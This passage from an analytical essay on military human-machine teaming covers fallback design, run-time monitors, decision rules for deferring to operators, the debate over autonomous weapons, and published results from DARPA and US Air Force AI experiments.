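| Circle | A short loss of link | Air defences are in range, or ice is forming |
| Continue with a reduced task | A doubtful detector on a drone that flies normally | The remaining task depends on the detector |
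| Hand over | A problem that develops slowly | The link is weak or only seconds remain |

When an identification is doubtful, an armed system's fallback is usually to hold fire. A naval gun defending a ship is a harder case, because the ship may be lost if the gun holds fire against a real missile.

Sometimes the system can adjust its settings and carry on. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* examines whether a detector can recover objects it misses in bad weather by using a different confidence threshold for each type of weather. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more real vehicles but also produces more false reports, so lowering the threshold suits a drone that marks vehicles for an analyst better than one that selects targets.

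Fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to cross a forbidden boundary. If the software deals with the most urgent danger first, the aircraft may avoid the ground and then cross the boundary. In a military operation, that boundary could be the edge of a neutral country's airspace.

An enemy may also trigger a fallback on purpose. If a drone always returns when it meets smoke, a few smoke generators can protect a road junction. A commander could accept more risk on an important mission by allowing the drone to continue, but should make that choice before launch.

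### Handing over in time

Handing over works only if the operator has time to understand the problem and act. The alarm must come early enough to cover

$$t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{operator}} + t_{\text{manoeuvre}},$$

where the terms are the time the monitor needs to confirm the problem, the delay in the link, the time the operator needs to understand and decide, and the time the vehicle needs to respond.

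In the fog example, the robot recognises an obstacle 30 m away while moving at 10 m/s. On a dry road it must start braking within 2.3 seconds. An operator who is watching another screen will probably spend that time finding out which robot has the problem. The robot should therefore brake by itself and hand control to the operator once it has stopped.

Other problems develop slowly enough for a useful warning. Suppose visibility around a drone is falling by 100 m a minute towards a limit of 800 m. If the monitor needs 30 seconds to confirm the trend, the operator needs a minute to decide, the drone needs 30 seconds to turn away and the link delay is negligible, the alarm threshold has to be 1,000 m. With a threshold of 900 m, the operator would still be deciding when the drone left its envelope. A threshold of 1,500 m would give more time but cause more false alarms, because on many days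 visibility would recover before it reached the limit.

One operator may supervise several drones, and a single fog bank can affect all of them at once. If each of four drones needs a minute of attention, the last one waits three minutes. Each drone should therefore have a fallback that starts automatically if the operator does not respond. The alarm should show which limit is involved, how much time remains and what the drone will do by default.

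### Unfamiliar inputs that no monitor flags

The monitors largely missed one failure in the runway experiment. When Dario and colleagues added a medium blur resembling frosted glass, the detector's error rate rose from 20 to 39 per cent of images, but the image-property monitor still flagged 19 per cent. The blur had evidently left all four measured properties within their usual ranges for most images. Together, the image-property and internal-signal monitors caught 29 per cent of errors and rejected 35 per cent of good results, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

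A designer who knew about this blur could add a measure of sharpness, but the next unfamiliar input might differ in some other way. In the same experiment, the image-property monitor caught every error under heavy artificial noise but about one in six under the medium frosted blur. An average of those two rates would therefore be a poor predictor of how many errors it would catch under a third kind of distortion.

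Decoys may be harder still to catch, because a good inflatable tank closely resembles the tanks in the training images and so gives a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs nothing to flag. Leahy and colleagues make the related point that neither out-of-distribution detection nor run-time monitoring is designed to reveal that the system's model of itself or its surroundings no longer matches reality. A unit can find some of these errors by comparing a sample of the detector's results with another source, such as a radar or a patrol on the ground. The sample should include images in which the detector reported nothing and no monitor raised an alarm.

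## Decision theory: criteria for giving a judgement to the machine

A unit can learn how often its detector is wrong by comparing a sample of the detector's results with those from a radar or a ground patrol. Before it lets the detector decide anything, it also needs to know how often its operators would be wrong on the same images, and the consequences of each kind of error. Psychologists and computer scientists have worked on comparing human and machine judgement since the 1950s, first with general lists of human and machine abilities and later with rules for individual cases.

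### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. It listed six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day, and five in which machines seemed to surpass people. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the list, which in shortened form is:

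| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning and calculation |
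| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers who take Fitts's list literally automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Critics object that some tasks suit neither machines nor people, that some suit both equally well, and that the better choice can change from one hour to the next. Others argue that handing over part of a job changes what remains, so the operator acquires new weaknesses that nobody measured. Fitts wrote in 1962 that making the list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

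De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a theory of which tasks engineers have automated, rather than as a guide to design. That seems the right use for it. The list has also aged, as Fitts and his colleagues expected it might. They knew of no machine that could reason inductively, which is roughly what learned models now do. A sonar operator relies on the first two abilities in the left-hand column, and whether a machine now does better at them depends on the sonar, the seabed and the training data.

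The 1951 report's warnings have lasted better. The report urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. It noted that a pilot who leans on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand, and it called for operators to have active roles. The same risk applies to delegation. If the machine takes all the easy contacts, the operator has to judge the hard ones with less practice.

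### When a formula beats an expert

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas forecast outcomes such as success at university and the risk of violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the experts had.

Later reviews covered far more studies and reached a similar result. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, examined 136 studies and found the formula almost always equal or superior. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), put the average advantage at about 10 per cent. The formula was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis,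 so in more than half it had no clear advantage.

Much of the experts' disadvantage comes from inconsistency. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to sort 861 patients into psychotic and neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers to estimate how much weight that clinician gave each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose answers they were fitted to, because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time.

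The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a clinician's weights, applied with perfect consistency, would give forecasts that correlate 0.6 with the outcome, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. If the clinician's judgements of the same case on two occasions correlate only 0.7 with each other, the forecasts correlate

$$0.6 \times \sqrt{0.7} = 0.50$$

with the outcome. Some of the clinician's knowledge is lost to noise.

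These studies support using a formula to combine evidence. They give weaker support for automating the whole judgement, because people often supplied the evidence. Grove and Meehl count interviewers' ratings among the data that a formula may combine. Similarly, a sonar operator could rate how sharp a contact's shadow looks, and a formula could combine that rating with the contact's size and depth.

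The results also come from studies of human health and behaviour, where researchers could later check the outcome and patients were not trying to defeat the formula. Mine-hunting is similar in one respect, because a diver can inspect the object, but predicting an enemy commander's intentions is much less similar.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed, although Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition served them well.

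Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions. They usually think of only one course of action, imagine carrying it out, and do so if they see no problem. This works because burning buildings give signs before they collapse and the commanders have seen many fires. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. In a 15-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

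Expertise can also cover one part of a job but not another, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. They cite a review that found expertise among photo interpreters and test pilots but poor performance among intelligence analysts. An analyst may therefore deserve trust when identifying a missile launcher in a photograph, but much less when predicting the day it will fire.

Bad feedback can make an expert steadily worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. A less obvious form of this problem arises in mine-hunting if divers inspect only the contacts that the operator reports, because the operator then finds out about false alarms but almost never about misses. Inspecting a random sample of the dismissed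 contacts would help correct this.

The unit also cannot rely on asking operators how sure they are. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. They recommend assessing the environment and the person's history of learning in it instead.

A learned model depends on much the same two conditions, since it needs regularities in the data and enough labelled examples of them. An unfamiliar type of mine may defeat both operator and machine. The operator may have one advantage, because a real expert can often tell when a situation is abnormal. But even a skilled expert may not judge better than the machine. Kahneman and Klein note that experienced clinicians can outperform novices and still lose to a simple formula. Their conditions can therefore rule out bad intuition but cannot replace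 a direct comparison of operator and machine.

### Rules for referring single cases

A machine can judge some cases and refer others to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best way to choose them for a recognition system that is allowed to abstain. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, the system should abstain whenever the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. If the machine is right with probability $p$, an error costs $L$ and a referral costs $c$, it should refer the case when

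$$(1-p)L > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If an error is ten times as bad as using an analyst's time on a case, the machine refers every case in which its probability of being right is below 90 per cent. This rule has the same form as the cost-loss rule for launching a drone, and it too depends on well-calibrated probabilities. The detector that labelled a tractor "tank, 94 per cent" would pass the threshold, so no analyst would check the image.

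Chow's rule assigns every referral the same cost, however well the analyst would do on that case. Computer scientists working on *learning to defer* removed this assumption. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that, if all errors cost the same, the machine should defer when

$$\max_y P(Y = y \mid x) \;\le\; P(M = Y \mid x).$$

The left side is the chance that the machine's best label for input $x$ is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert's answer $M$ matches the truth $Y$. Suppose the machine has an 85 per cent chance of being right about one contact and the expert 70 per cent, while on a second contact the machine has 92 per cent and the expert 97. A fixed 90 per cent threshold sends the first contact to the expert and leaves the second with the machine, so each goes to the judge less likely to be right. Mozannar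 and Sontag also subtract a penalty for using the expert's time. If that penalty equals a tenth of an error, the expert's 97 counts as 87 and the machine should keep the second contact.

Mozannar and Sontag train such a system by adding a "defer" label to the ordinary ones. For each training example, the program raises the score of the correct label, and also that of "defer" if the expert got the example right. If the best label for a case has an 80 per cent chance of being right and the expert has a 90 per cent chance, an ideally trained system would give that label a share of 0.8/1.9, or 42 per cent, and "defer" a share of 0.9/1.9, or 47 per cent. "Defer" has the largest share, so the case goes to the expert.

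Training the two parts together can also improve the machine's own judgements. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and a model that can separate classes only with a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fit neither, whereas one trained with the expert's answers can be fitted to the smaller group and defer the rest. Similarly, a small computer on an uncrewed boat might judge other objects better if it left half-buried mines to the operator.

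The method needs records of expert decisions on cases whose true answers are known, and many forces may not have kept such records. Some of the experts in Mozannar and Sontag's experiments were simulated, including those who read chest X-rays, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work with tired operators at sea. The expert may also have information that the machine lacks. In the friendly convoy example, nothing in the image would prompt the machine to defer, because the warning came over the radio. Operators therefore need a way to take over a case that the machine has not referred to them.

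Crews change too, and a rule fitted to one operator may work badly for the next. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces how these methods were extended from one expert to several, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the case where the available experts vary. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites other work on deliberate attacks, changing conditions and the distribution of work among experts. All three problems would arise in a military system. For example, an enemy who could make the machine defer every decision would overload the operator without having to jam anything.

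### What a fair test requires

All of these rules require a measured comparison of the operator and the machine. A fair comparison gives both the same cases, information and time, and penalises the same error equally. The cases should lie within the machine's envelope, and the operators should be the people who would do the job.

Each requirement guards against a particular mistake. If the test set contains only contacts that operators once reported, it leaves out the mines they missed and makes the operators look better than they are. If testers give an operator a minute per contact when the ship allows ten seconds, the score does not show how well the operator would do on board. Comparing the machine with the squadron's best analyst is similarly unrepresentative if a new recruit stands most of the watches.

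Comparing the operator and the machine on equal information requires care, because operators in service may have a radio and a chart that the machine lacks. Testers can run the comparison twice, first giving the operator only the sensor data and then everything the operator would normally have. If the operator outperforms the machine only in the second run, the advantage comes from the extra information, and testers may be able to give some of it to the machine.

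In its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends using human performance standards as a benchmark. Testers take established standards of training and proficiency, measure how well people do the key tasks, and require the system to meet or exceed that baseline. The guidebook gives no figures. It notes that relevant human standards may not exist, that some are subjective and need expert interpretation, and that existing standards may be hard to adapt to new kinds of capability. The department is still developing tools for the method.

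The choice of baseline matters. If a training school passes operators at 80 per cent and those in service average 92, a machine that scores 85 exceeds the training standard but does worse than the people it replaces. "Meet or exceed" also does not specify what to do when the machine makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, as is usual.

### A mine-hunting example

A survey boat's sonar picks up 1,000 contacts on a smooth seabed, and 20 of them are mines. It then picks up another 1,000 on a seabed covered in rocks and debris, again with 20 mines. An operator and a machine each judge all the contacts, with these invented results:

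| Seabed | Judge | Mines missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Operator | 3 | 50 |
| Smooth | Machine | 2 | 100 |
| Cluttered | Operator | 4 | 120 |
| Cluttered | Machine | 5 | 300 |

Let a missed mine cost as much as $k$ false alarms. On the smooth seabed the operator's errors cost $3k + 50$ and the machine's cost $2k + 100$, so the machine is the better judge only if

$$2k + 100 < 3k + 50, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k > 50.$$

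On the cluttered seabed the machine misses more mines and also raises more false alarms, so the operator wins whatever the value of $k$.

The commander has to set $k$. If an underwater vehicle takes 20 minutes to inspect a false alarm, using the machine on the smooth seabed finds one more mine but adds 50 false alarms, which take nearly 17 hours to inspect. The extra mine is worth that time before a troopship enters the channel, but perhaps not when the same vehicle has three other channels to clear by morning.

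A delegation rule that gives smooth seabed to the machine and cluttered seabed to the operator misses 6 mines with 220 false alarms. The operator alone misses 7 with 170 false alarms, so the rule is better if $k$ is above 50. Pooling the results from the two seabeds would hide this advantage. The machine alone also misses 7 mines but raises 400 false alarms, which would make the operator look like the better choice whatever the value of $k$.

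The rule depends on knowing which seabed the boat is over. Take $k = 100$. For every 1,000 contacts, giving smooth seabed to the machine saves the equivalent of 50 false alarms, while giving it cluttered seabed by mistake costs 280. If $q$ is the probability that the seabed is smooth, the machine should have the job only if

$$50q > 280(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > 0.85.$$

When a chart or a seabed classifier is less certain than that, the operator should judge.

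The choice also depends on how common mines are. If only 2 of the 1,000 contacts on the smooth seabed were mines, and each judge's error rates stayed the same, the machine would miss 0.1 fewer mines on average but still raise about 50 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if missing a mine were more than about 500 times as bad as a false alarm. A machine can therefore look like the better choice on a test range seeded with many mines, even if most of its alarms in service will be false.

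The machine's threshold can also be adjusted. Before accepting the ratio of 50, testers should raise the threshold until the machine gives only 50 false alarms on the smooth seabed. If it still misses only 2 mines there, it is better than the operator at any ratio, but if it misses 4, the operator is better at that setting.

If a real test produced these results, it would provide little evidence about which judge misses fewer mines on the smooth seabed, because the two differ by a single mine. Three misses in 20 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 3 to 38 per cent, and two misses with a rate of about 1 to 32 per cent. Testers would need nearly 700 mines for each judge to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true miss rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Showing both judges the same mines can reduce that number, especially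 if they tend to miss the same ones. The difference in false alarms is much better established, because it is based on 980 harmless contacts.

### What an average can hide

Counting errors gives all errors of one kind equal weight, even though some are far worse than others. Suppose an operator makes 10 minor errors in 1,000 judgements and a machine makes 5. But the machine also mistakes a friendly vessel for a target once in 10,000 judgements, which does as much harm as 1,000 minor errors. Its average harm per 1,000 judgements is equivalent to 105 minor errors, compared with the operator's 10. A test of 1,000 cases would probably not reveal the severe error.

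A fleet that runs the same software shares the same faults. Suppose each of 20 operators has a 10 per cent chance of missing a new type of mine. On average 2 will miss it, and if their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 will is negligible. If 20 boats carry one model, and that model has a 10 per cent chance of being unable to detect the new mine, the average number of misses is again 2, but there is a 90 per cent chance that every boat finds the mine and a 10 per cent chance that none does. An enemy who discovers the weakness can lay that mine everywhere. Operators who trained at the same school also share some blind spots, so the difference is smaller in practice.

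Poor calibration makes any rule that relies on the machine's confidence unreliable. If a machine reports 95 per cent confidence on 200 contacts but is right about only 150, a 90 per cent threshold lets it judge them all, and it makes 50 errors where the commander expects 10. Operators who are right 85 per cent of the time on those contacts would have made 30. The unit should check the machine's calibration separately in each part of the envelope, because calibration that is good on average can still be poor in the conditions where referral matters.

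Sometimes the operator has too little time to judge. A missile that flies at 300 m/s and is detected 6 km from its target arrives in 20 seconds. If an operator needs 25 seconds to identify it and respond, the alternative to the machine's judgement is no defence, and the operator's accuracy in a calm test is irrelevant. The 1951 report similarly argued that a person cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without having followed the situation for a short time beforehand. The time available depends partly on design, though. A radar placed further forward, which detects the missile 12 km from its target, gives the operator 40 seconds.

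Letting a person overrule the machine can also make the results worse. Suppose the machine gets 950 of 1,000 two-way judgements right, and the operator reverses 60 of the 1,000, of which 20 were errors and 40 were correct. The total falls to 930. When all errors are equally harmful, overriding improves the results only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases that the operator reverses. But if the 20 corrected errors were missed mines and the 40 new ones were false alarms, the overrides would be worthwhile as long as a miss did more than twice as much harm as a false alarm. A unit can check whether overrides help by recording each one and what the object turned out to be. Experiments on human-machine teams measure the same thing under controlled conditions.

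### The dispute over force

Everything so far assumes that the better judge is the one whose errors do less harm. People have long disputed whether that holds for a decision to kill. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes shoot because they are frightened, exhausted or angry about a friend's death. A robot would not shoot for these reasons, and because its own survival matters less, it can wait for a clearer view when a soldier would feel compelled to fire first. On this argument, if robots killed fewer civilians, refusing to use them would lead to more civilian deaths.

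Schraagen lists the main objections to such weapons. Opponents fear breaches of two principles of the law of war, distinction and proportionality. They also argue that no one could be held accountable for a killing in which no human took part, and that such weapons dehumanise war.

Distinction means telling combatants and military objects from civilians. For an object such as a tank, testers can establish the right answer and compare machine with soldier much as they would for mines. This is harder when the machine or soldier must classify a person. In the earlier example of the man with a rifle, a gesture may be all that distinguishes an attack from a surrender.

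Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose an ammunition truck is parked beside a house with five people inside. Two conscientious commanders may disagree about whether to strike it, and nobody will be able to establish afterwards which of them was right. Critics conclude that this is a value judgement, with no correct answer for a machine to find. The best reply in support of Arkin's position is that people can make the value judgement in advance. A commander could forbid any strike when a civilian is within 200 m of the target, and a machine might keep to that limit more reliably than a frightened crew.

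Critics can answer that the value of a target changes during a mission. The truck matters a great deal while the guns it supplies are firing, and hardly at all once their crews have surrendered. A fixed limit can't reflect that change unless someone updates it. This objection seems strong for a weapon that searches for hours and weaker for one that strikes within minutes of the commander's decision. A very cautious limit avoids some of the difficulty but lets many lawful targets go.

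Critics hold that killing a person requires another person who decides to do it and can answer for it, even if the machine would make fewer mistakes. Defenders reply that the commander who launches the weapon is responsible, as with artillery. Schraagen supports a version of this reply, pointing out that deliberate targeting may involve hundreds of people over months, and that looking only at the moment of attack overlooks the control these people have.

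The critics' best answer is that responsibility for launching a weapon is different from responsibility for a particular death. If the machine mistakes a wedding party for a platoon in a way nobody could foresee, it seems unfair to blame the commander as if the commander had chosen those victims, and if hundreds of planners share the blame, none of them may be held responsible. Defenders can reply that soldiers' mistakes also often go unpunished, and that civilians would probably rather be alive than have someone to blame. That is reasonable, but only if the machine actually kills fewer civilians in war. Schraagen himself warns that weapons that search a wide area for a general class of target carry more risk in populated places.

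A fair test could therefore settle part of Arkin's case, for particular targets in particular conditions. It could not show that a commander's limit on civilian harm was right, or that accuracy makes up for the absence of a human decision. The two sides may be able to agree on a machine that can stop an attack but not start one. A person would still make the decision to kill, and the machine would prevent some of the unlawful attacks that concern Arkin. It would also stop some lawful attacks that soldiers need to defend themselves, so before relying on it, a force would have to count both the lawful attacks it stops and the unlawful ones it misses.

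## Controlled experiments: humans, machines and teams on the same task

In a controlled experiment, people and machines attempt the same task while the experimenter decides what each side knows and how long it has. The US military has run such comparisons in air combat and battle planning, and researchers have run many more on civilian tasks. The machine did better in the best-known military comparisons, but these do not meet the previous section's test for a fair comparison because the two sides had different information or preparation.

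### A simulated dogfight in 2020

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to see whether AI agents could learn to fight another aircraft at close range. Eight teams took part, including Lockheed Martin and Georgia Tech's research institute (DARPA, 2020). The agents first fought one another. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the winner, from the Maryland company Heron Systems, scored 213 kills in those rounds and lost its aircraft 16 times.

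Heron's agent then flew against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's highly selective weapons instructor course. He wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with a joystick. Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event, announced a 5–0 win for the agent on 20 August 2020. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried evasive manoeuvres, which kept him alive longer, but he never fired a shot.

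If the agent and the pilot were evenly matched, the agent would win 5–0 only about 3 per cent of the time. But an agent that wins 55 per cent of rounds would do it one time in 20. All five rounds were also against the same pilot.

The two sides also had very different information. Aviation Week's *DARPA* article on the trials says the agent had "perfect-state information" on both aircraft, meaning exact data on their positions and movements. A pilot has to estimate what the opponent is doing by looking. The Washington Times (2024) later reported that the agent had also not learned the rules that keep pilots safe in training, so it could take risks that a pilot learns to avoid.

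The trials therefore showed that software could outfly a very good pilot in a simulator when it knew exactly where everything was. They did not test whether it could find or identify an enemy. C4ISRNET quoted a similarly narrow claim from Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA: "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works". The organisers could have learned more by adding errors to the agent's data until it knew only about as much as Banger could see. If it had then started losing, its advantage would have come mainly from having better information.

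### AI pilots in a real aircraft

DARPA and the Air Force next put AI agents into the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. Defense One (2024) reports that the team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the aircraft flew a dogfight against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. According to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to take over.

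Officials would not say who won, so the public results do not show whether the agent or the pilot fought better. DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the purpose was to show that the team could test AI agents safely in air combat. The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That is an average of more than 4,700 lines per flight, so the flights tested a series of versions and cannot count as 21 trials of one system.

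The latest published results come from April 2026. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents carried out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. Lockheed Martin presents this as a move away from simulated target data in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). It is an advance on 2020 because the agent had to work with what a sensor could detect.

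Neither account mentions a human pilot flying the same intercepts for comparison. Lockheed Martin gives the number of intercepts but not of attempts. With 95 per cent confidence, even 27 successes in 27 attempts would show only that the system succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. The flights left from an air base in the Mojave Desert, so they probably provide little evidence about performance in cloud, which can hide a target's heat.

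In a parallel programme, the testers tried out a form of run-time assurance: safety rules that stop the aircraft from breaking operating limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that tests have also begun on other F-16s that AI agents can fly.

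### Choosing weapons in seconds

Planning experiments offer a more direct comparison because the same judges can score answers from people and software. In the Air Force's series, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for one step of *battle management*, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Battle managers then try the tools in simulated missions.

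The first DASH took place in April 2025. The Air Force said AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes. The second, in July 2025, covered choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools, and airmen from air control squadrons used them. The scenario was an air attack on enemy territory, with army, navy, space and cyber capabilities also available. The organisers measured speed and the number and quality of options.

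The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the machines answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was "on par with human performance".

Major General Robert Claude, who worked with the team behind the experiments, was more cautious when he spoke to reporters that September. He said people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with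 Limitations of AI* reports the same fault. Claude did not say how often the software chose sensors unsuited to the weather.

Henley and Claude could both be right. The official account mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. If people were right equally often, their three plans would include about two good and one bad, while the tool's ten would include about seven good and three bad. The tool would have the same error rate but produce more bad plans for somebody to find.

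The time saved then depends on how long checking takes. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check each plan. Checking all ten takes 50 minutes, three times as long as people took to write their three plans. An officer who stops at the first valid plan needs about seven minutes on average. Checking all 6,000 solutions from one company would take 500 hours. These estimates assume that the officer notices the faults, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors are harder to catch.

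Reports of the speed advantage vary widely for the same reason. Breaking Defense divided the number of plans by the time and got a factor of 400. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, gave a factor of 16 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He did not explain the figure, but it may include the time people spent using the tools. The useful figure for a commander is the time from receiving the problem to having a checked plan.

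Some of the faults should be easy to fix. Ohlund said that one change to an algorithm would have made more than 90 per cent of a company's recommendations valid, up from about 70. If so, a single flaw caused at least two thirds of that tool's invalid plans. Ten plans that share a flaw also offer less choice than their number suggests. For the infrared example, developers could add a rule like those in the Army's weather decision aid.

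### When the best tool scored 97 per cent

In the third DASH, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship adrift at sea. They had to produce complete courses of action, with timing, routes, fuel and supporting forces. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that judges considered 48 per cent of the human plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent of those from the best AI tool. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the AI systems took less than one.

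Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally use.

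Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included statistics on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure. The company with the best tool had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for its software. The experiment therefore compared a raw briefing with a prepared one, as well as people with software. The Air Force could separate the effect of the preparation from that of the software by giving another group of battle managers the prepared version, perhaps as a searchable table.

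The 97 per cent is also the score of the best tool, while the 48 per cent is for all the human plans together. Picking the best of several scores exaggerates quality. If seven tools each had a true validity rate of 85 per cent and judges scored 30 plans from each, chance alone would raise the average top score to about 93 per cent. That eight-point rise is far too small to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but the same tool might score lower next time. Henley does not report how many plans the judges scored or whether they knew which plans came from software.

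Weather is a bigger gap in the evidence. The simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers introduced some effects by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delay. Closing an airfield tests whether a planner can find another one, but not whether the planner recognises that cloud will block an infrared sensor's view, the fault Claude had described after the previous experiment. The 97 per cent figure therefore does not show whether the tools had learned to match sensors to the weather.

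The third DASH also tested the tools for *hallucinations*, the false or irrelevant statements that language models sometimes produce. Ohlund's team observed none, although he warned that such models may not be trained on military terms. Breaking Defense notes that restricting a model to a defined set of checked data, as the organisers did here, is a well-known way to reduce hallucinations. But if the team had checked 100 plans and found none, a true rate of up to about 3 per cent would still be plausible.

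The result is a good reason to let software draft options on unfamiliar problems when it has clean data and a person checks the drafts. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### Linking several tools together

The 2026 experiments are more ambitious, but their published results are more limited. In May, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. The first identified and categorised objects in incoming information, the second matched them with available capabilities, and the third generated courses of action. Different companies built the tools for each step. Ohlund said analysis was continuing but early trends showed a significant gain in speed, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force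 combine multiple AI tools*.

Teams in another DASH, in July 2026, were asked to automate recommendations for acting on targets and to generate courses of action, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes changing rules of engagement and a crew led by a member of the Space Force, but gives no figures for speed or validity.

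| Experiment | People | AI tools | Share of plans judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Roughly equal; about 70% for one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48%, best tool 97% |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes per task (one officer's account) | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | No figure given |
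| DASH, July 2026 | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given |

Validity matters more when one tool's output becomes the next tool's input. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, that falls to 73 per cent. According to Breaking Defense, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. Thirteen steps at 97 per cent each would give 67 per cent. People can correct errors between steps, but each check uses some of the time the tools save.

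Future experiments may be harder to score because Ohlund wants to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, and experienced judges may disagree about which plans are valid. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that an Air Force official also expects AI to transform wargames themselves. If AI models played the enemy or judged the plans, they could share a blind spot with the tools under test, and nobody would notice the resulting error in the score.

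### Why a team can do worse than its better member

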